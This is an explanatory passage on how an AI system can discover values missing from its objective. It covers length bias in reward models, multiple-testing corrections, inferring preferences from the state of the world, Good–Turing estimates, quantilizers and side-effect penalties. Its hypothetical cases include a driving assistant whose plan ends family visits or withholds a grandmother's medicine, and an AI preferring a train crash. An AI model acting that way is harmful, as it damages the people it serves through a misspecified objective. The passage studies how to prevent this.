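Developers often treat the effect of length as a bias. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes how Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark judged by language models, can correct for this effect with a length term in its scoring model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also tries to remove the effect, but leaves open whether people's preferences are independent of length, since users sometimes ask for more detail.

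The most likely explanation is that people use length as a sign of something else. PRISM participants saw longer responses as more factual and covering more viewpoints. An AI should therefore put informativeness on its list and treat length as weak evidence of it, except for people who say they want short answers.

An apparent conflict between people's words and their choices can also be a measurement error. PRISM participants rated how important seven attributes, such as safety and factuality, were to them. When Chen and colleagues measured these attributes from the text, for instance by counting cautious phrases as a sign of safety, people who gave an attribute higher priority didn't reliably reward it more (0.08 points on average, p = .31). They did reward it more when the researchers measured each attribute by how other participants perceived the model that wrote the response (0.93 points,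 p < .001). An AI should therefore check that it is measuring what people meant before it concludes that they don't act on what they endorse.

### False discoveries

If an AI tests enough candidates, some will seem to matter just by chance. For example, if it tests 1,000 variables that nobody cares about and accepts any whose link to people's choices would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it will accept about 50.

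If the candidates also include 20 variables that people do care about, each with an 80% chance of passing, the AI accepts about 66 variables, but people care about only 16 of them. The table compares some remedies.

| Method | Irrelevant variables accepted | Real variables found, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Test once at 5% | 50 | 16 |
| Test the 66 again on fresh data at 5% | 2.5 | 13 |
| Bonferroni correction | 0.05 | 2 |
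| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 0.5 | 5 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each variable has to pass at 0.005% instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it misses most of the real variables. Benjamini–Hochberg aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted variables below a chosen level, here 10%. It ranks all m results from the smallest p-value to the largest, finds the last one for which

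p_k ≤ (k/m) · 10%

and accepts everything up to that point. Retesting does well in the table partly because it uses twice as much data. With the same amount, Bonferroni would find about nine of the 20.

Researchers who look for candidate values use these corrections. Movva and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction when deciding which of their autoencoder's variables had accurate descriptions. In the PRISM study, people who rated helpfulness as more important seemed to give more weight to relevance (p = .02), but correcting for the seven attributes tested raised p to .15. With raw importance ratings instead of each person's relative priorities, the corrected p was .025. A correction for the number of tests doesn't account for the choice between two reasonable ways of measuring the same thing.

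Fresh data and corrections don't rule out a variable that only accompanies the real one. If the bakery is always on the grandmother's road, every new batch of trips will suggest that the bakery matters. New data from Community Alignment would probably also suggest that people dislike advice about sustainability, even though their objection seems to be that the advice is irrelevant. The AI has to intervene to tell such variables apart. These remedies also can't supply a candidate that nobody proposed, or show that people endorse the ones that pass.

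Strict corrections are especially likely to reject variables that matter in rare situations. The principle about comforting the bereaved got all six of its pairs right, which had a 1.6% chance of happening by luck. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 candidates, it would need at least 15 pairs, even if it got every one right. For variables like this, it makes more sense to ask people directly than to wait for more data.

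### Choices the list can't explain

To extend its list, an AI can start with the choices that its current variables fail to predict, though some of these are just noise. The twelve features in the PRISM study, together with the effects of model and position, accounted for only 26% of the variation in ratings of responses to the same prompt. Missing variables and people's inconsistency each cause some of the rest.

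A reward model can help to separate the two. If it reliably predicts a group of new choices that the readable list gets wrong, something in the text must explain those choices, and the AI can look for what the responses have in common. Movva and colleagues found that their variables captured about two-thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing, which leaves about a third unexplained.

The AI should probably look first for variables that many people share. Chen and colleagues found that information about individual participants improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. Participants differed in stable ways, but a typical person had only six conversations, too few to measure those differences well.

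This guide fails when an AI uses its list to explain a choice wrongly, as the driving assistant did when it decided that the family enjoyed sitting in the car. A robot that tests its confidence in its list misses such errors too.

### Plans that go outside the usual range

An AI can also examine its own plans. An incomplete objective tends to push whatever it omits to an extreme, so before acting, the AI can predict the plan's effects on everything in its world model and flag the largest departures from normal. A simple measure is

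departure = (planned value − usual value) / usual variation

Suppose the family normally visits the grandmother four times a month, give or take one, and the assistant's time-saving plan includes no visits. The departure is (0 − 4)/1 = −4. Suppose the plan also raises left turns from 200 to 230 a month, where the usual variation is 40. That departure is only (230 − 200)/40 = 0.75, so the assistant should ask about the visits first.

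Cross and colleagues give an example of why the outcome the plan leads to deserves special attention. An AI controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, at 0. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1, so it would choose the crash. If people value every setting below 1, an objective that leads to the worst outcome can pass any test that allows even one disagreement.

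This guide needs no record of human choices, and the AI can use it to find a problem before any harm occurs. But a departure isn't always bad, since curing a disease takes the number of patients far below its usual range. A flagged variable is therefore only a candidate, and the AI has to show people the predicted change itself so that they can judge it. The AI also needs a fixed baseline. If it updates the usual range every month, it could end the visits gradually without ever flagging them.

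### Things people have already arranged

People's surroundings contain evidence of what they care about. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine that Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door. The shortest path goes through a vase, which she forgets to mention. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now.

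This evidence can be strong. Suppose that Alice has crossed the room ten times, and that one of two equally short paths goes through the vase. If she doesn't care which path she takes, the vase has a (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%, chance of surviving all ten crossings. If she cares about the vase and avoids it 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%. An intact vase therefore favors the second explanation by more than 900 to 1. An unmarked carpet is no evidence either way, because it would look the same if she had walked on it.

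The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It looks for the weights w that make the observed state s0 most likely:

P(s0 | w) = Σ P(past, s0 | w)

The sum runs over every sequence of events that could have led to s0. In the model, Alice usually takes the better action. The robot then adds the inferred weights to the reward for the task it was given.

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds:

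- In the room with the vase, the robot went around it.
- In an orchard, it saw two apples in a basket that had started empty. It inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and went on picking them, although nobody had given it a task.
- In a room with a toy train, one of two batteries was gone and the train was running. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and put in the remaining battery when the train needed it.
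- In another room, the vase was far from any path that Alice would have taken, but on the robot's own path. Its survival was no evidence that she cared, and the robot broke it.

The robot avoided the distant vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it considered pasts in which she might have walked into the vase. The robot also has to assume how long she has been acting. If it assumes she took 100 steps to collect two apples, it concludes that she doesn't care much about apples.

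The more basic limitation for an AI with no list of values is that the researchers supplied the variables, including the number of broken vases, and the method found only their weights.

### A version that learns its own variables

*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the hand-written variables with learned ones. A single observed state contains too little information to show which variables to build, so a neural network trained only on that state might learn to give a high score to that exact state and nothing else. The paper therefore first trains an autoencoder on other data, mostly random movements, to describe any state with a short set of numbers. These numbers serve as the variables, and the reward is a weighted sum of them.

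There are also too many possible pasts to add up, so the method samples them:

1. It starts from the observed state and simulates backward to guess what the person did.
2. It then simulates forward from that starting point, using its current guess about what the person wants.
3. It raises the weights on variables that are higher in the backward simulation and lowers the weights on those that are higher in the forward one.

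If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward simulation but not in the backward one. The update then increases the value assigned to an intact vase.

The researchers tested the method on simulated bodies. They trained a controller on the true reward, took one state from its behavior, and measured how well a new controller could do given only that state. They also tried a simpler method that rewards any state similar to the observed one. The table gives average scores on the true reward.

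| Task | Controller trained on the true reward | Simulating the past | Similarity to the observed state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The simpler method did better on three of the four tasks, although each result averages only three runs and some vary a lot. Simulating the past was better at producing more complex behavior. It learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg from a single state, which the simpler method couldn't do.

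These results show that an AI can infer a goal from one state without a hand-written list, but not that it can find human values this way. When Lindner and colleagues returned to the room with the vase, they used the original hand-written variables, because nothing about the doors would have led an autoencoder to treat them as important. An autoencoder learns what varies in its data, which may have little to do with what people care about. Its variables also have no names, so people can't easily endorse or reject them.

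An AI could still find candidates by looking for arrangements that would be unlikely without somebody's effort, such as a spare key to the grandmother's house or a weekly visit in the calendar. But the state of the world can mislead. A room may be messy only because its owner is busy, and a city is shaped by many people whose actions interfere with one another, so it may not be what any of them wanted.

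People also care about things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which is there in spite of human action. An AI that looked only for signs of effort would miss it, and so might one that looked only at unexplained choices. A check on the AI's plans would catch it, since any plan that used up the oxygen would push the oxygen level far outside its usual range. For an AI that can make large changes, that check seems the most urgent of the three.

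### Estimating what remains unseen

Suppose an AI has recorded 400 mentions of things people care about, and 24 of them name a value that appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next mention names a new value is

P(new) ≈ (values seen exactly once) / (all mentions) = 24/400 = 6%

We can see why by removing each of the 400 mentions in turn and checking whether its value appears among the other 399. For 24 of them, or 6%, it doesn't, so the next mention should have about a 6% chance of naming a new value. If another 100 interviews would yield 100 mentions, the AI can expect at most about six new values from them, and it can weigh this against the cost of the interviews.

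The estimate assumes that the next mention comes from the same source in the same way as the earlier ones. If one person repeats an unusual value four times, it no longer counts as a value seen once, so it is better to count people than mentions. The estimate also depends on how values are labeled, because an AI that records "honesty" and "truthfulness" separately will have more values that appear once than an AI that merges them. If a system deletes rare values to protect privacy, as Anthropic's did with Claude's conversations, no values seen once remain, and the estimate would be zero however much was missing.

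We also can't tell from a 6% chance how many values are missing or how much they matter. There could be 60 that each account for 0.1% of mentions, or 6,000 that each account for 0.001%.

Most importantly, the estimate doesn't account for values that the source never mentions. If people take oxygen for granted and never mention it, the estimate could fall to zero and be accurate about the next mention while oxygen is still missing from the list. PRISM's survey, for example, asked everyone about the same attributes, so none of them appeared only once and the estimate would be zero. Yet the feature with the strongest link to ratings was length, which wasn't in the survey.

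A low estimate is therefore a reason to change sources. If interviews have almost stopped producing new values, the AI could turn to physical corrections or to the state of people's homes. If half the values it finds there are new, the interviews systematically missed some values. If several very different sources add almost nothing, stopping is more reasonable, though all of them may miss the same values. How low the estimate should be before the AI stops depends on what it will do with the list. An assistant that suggests routes can stop much sooner than one that makes changes people can't undo.

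### Acting on an incomplete list

No search can guarantee a complete list, so an AI also needs a way to act that does limited damage when something is missing from it. One option is to optimize less. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of actions, ranked by score, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

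Suppose the driving assistant has 100 plans for the week, similar to ones the family has followed before, with scores from 1 to 100 for saving time and money. The highest-scoring plan leaves the grandmother without her medicine, which isn't on the assistant's list.

| Rule | Average score | Chance of the harmful plan |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best plan | 100 | 100% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 95.5 | 10% |
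| Quantilizer, q = 50% | 75.5 | 2% |
| Pick any plan at random | 50.5 | 1% |

A quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as a random pick to choose any given action. With q = 10%, its expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of picking at random, even if nobody knows which variable is missing.

A quantilizer seems to lose little usefulness here because many plans are nearly as good as the best. It loses much more when good actions are rare. If one drug design in a million works, a quantilizer with q = 10% will choose it at most once in 100,000 attempts, and lowering q enough to find it removes the protection. The risk also grows with repeated use. If the harmful plan is available every week, a 10% chance of choosing it each week becomes a more than 99% chance of choosing it at least once in a year. The actions the quantilizer starts with also have to be fairly safe. At the railway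 junction, picking a setting at random causes a crash a quarter of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 50% causes a crash half the time.

Another option is to penalize side effects, meaning changes that the task doesn't require. The simplest version subtracts a penalty for any difference from the starting state:

score = task reward − λ · (distance from the starting state)

The number λ sets how strongly the AI avoids change. A second version, relative reachability, penalizes the AI for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. It penalizes breaking a vase, for example, because no later action can restore the vase.

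Shah and colleagues compared both penalties with their own method. Each penalty protected the vase in both rooms, including the distant vase that their method broke, because a penalty doesn't depend on evidence that Alice cared. When the toy train was fragile, the simple penalty made the robot break it at once to stop the train's position from changing. Relative reachability avoided this mistake.

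Both penalties also blocked changes that Alice wanted. Neither robot picked any apples, and neither would use up a battery to keep the train running when its task didn't mention the train. Even when the task did include the train, the robots succeeded only if the penalty was small. A larger λ protects more of what the list omits but makes the AI less useful.

Another weakness of the simple penalty is that it measures distance using only the variables on the AI's list. If the number of broken vases isn't on the list, the AI receives no penalty for breaking a vase. Relative reachability uses states of the world instead, so it doesn't need the list, but the AI has to know how its actions affect which states remain possible.

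An AI could reduce these drawbacks by penalizing large changes only until people have seen and approved them. The robot would ask Alice once about the batteries and then keep the train running. She would have to answer a question about each new kind of change, so the robot would need to judge which changes are alike. If it judged wrongly, it could make a change she had never considered.
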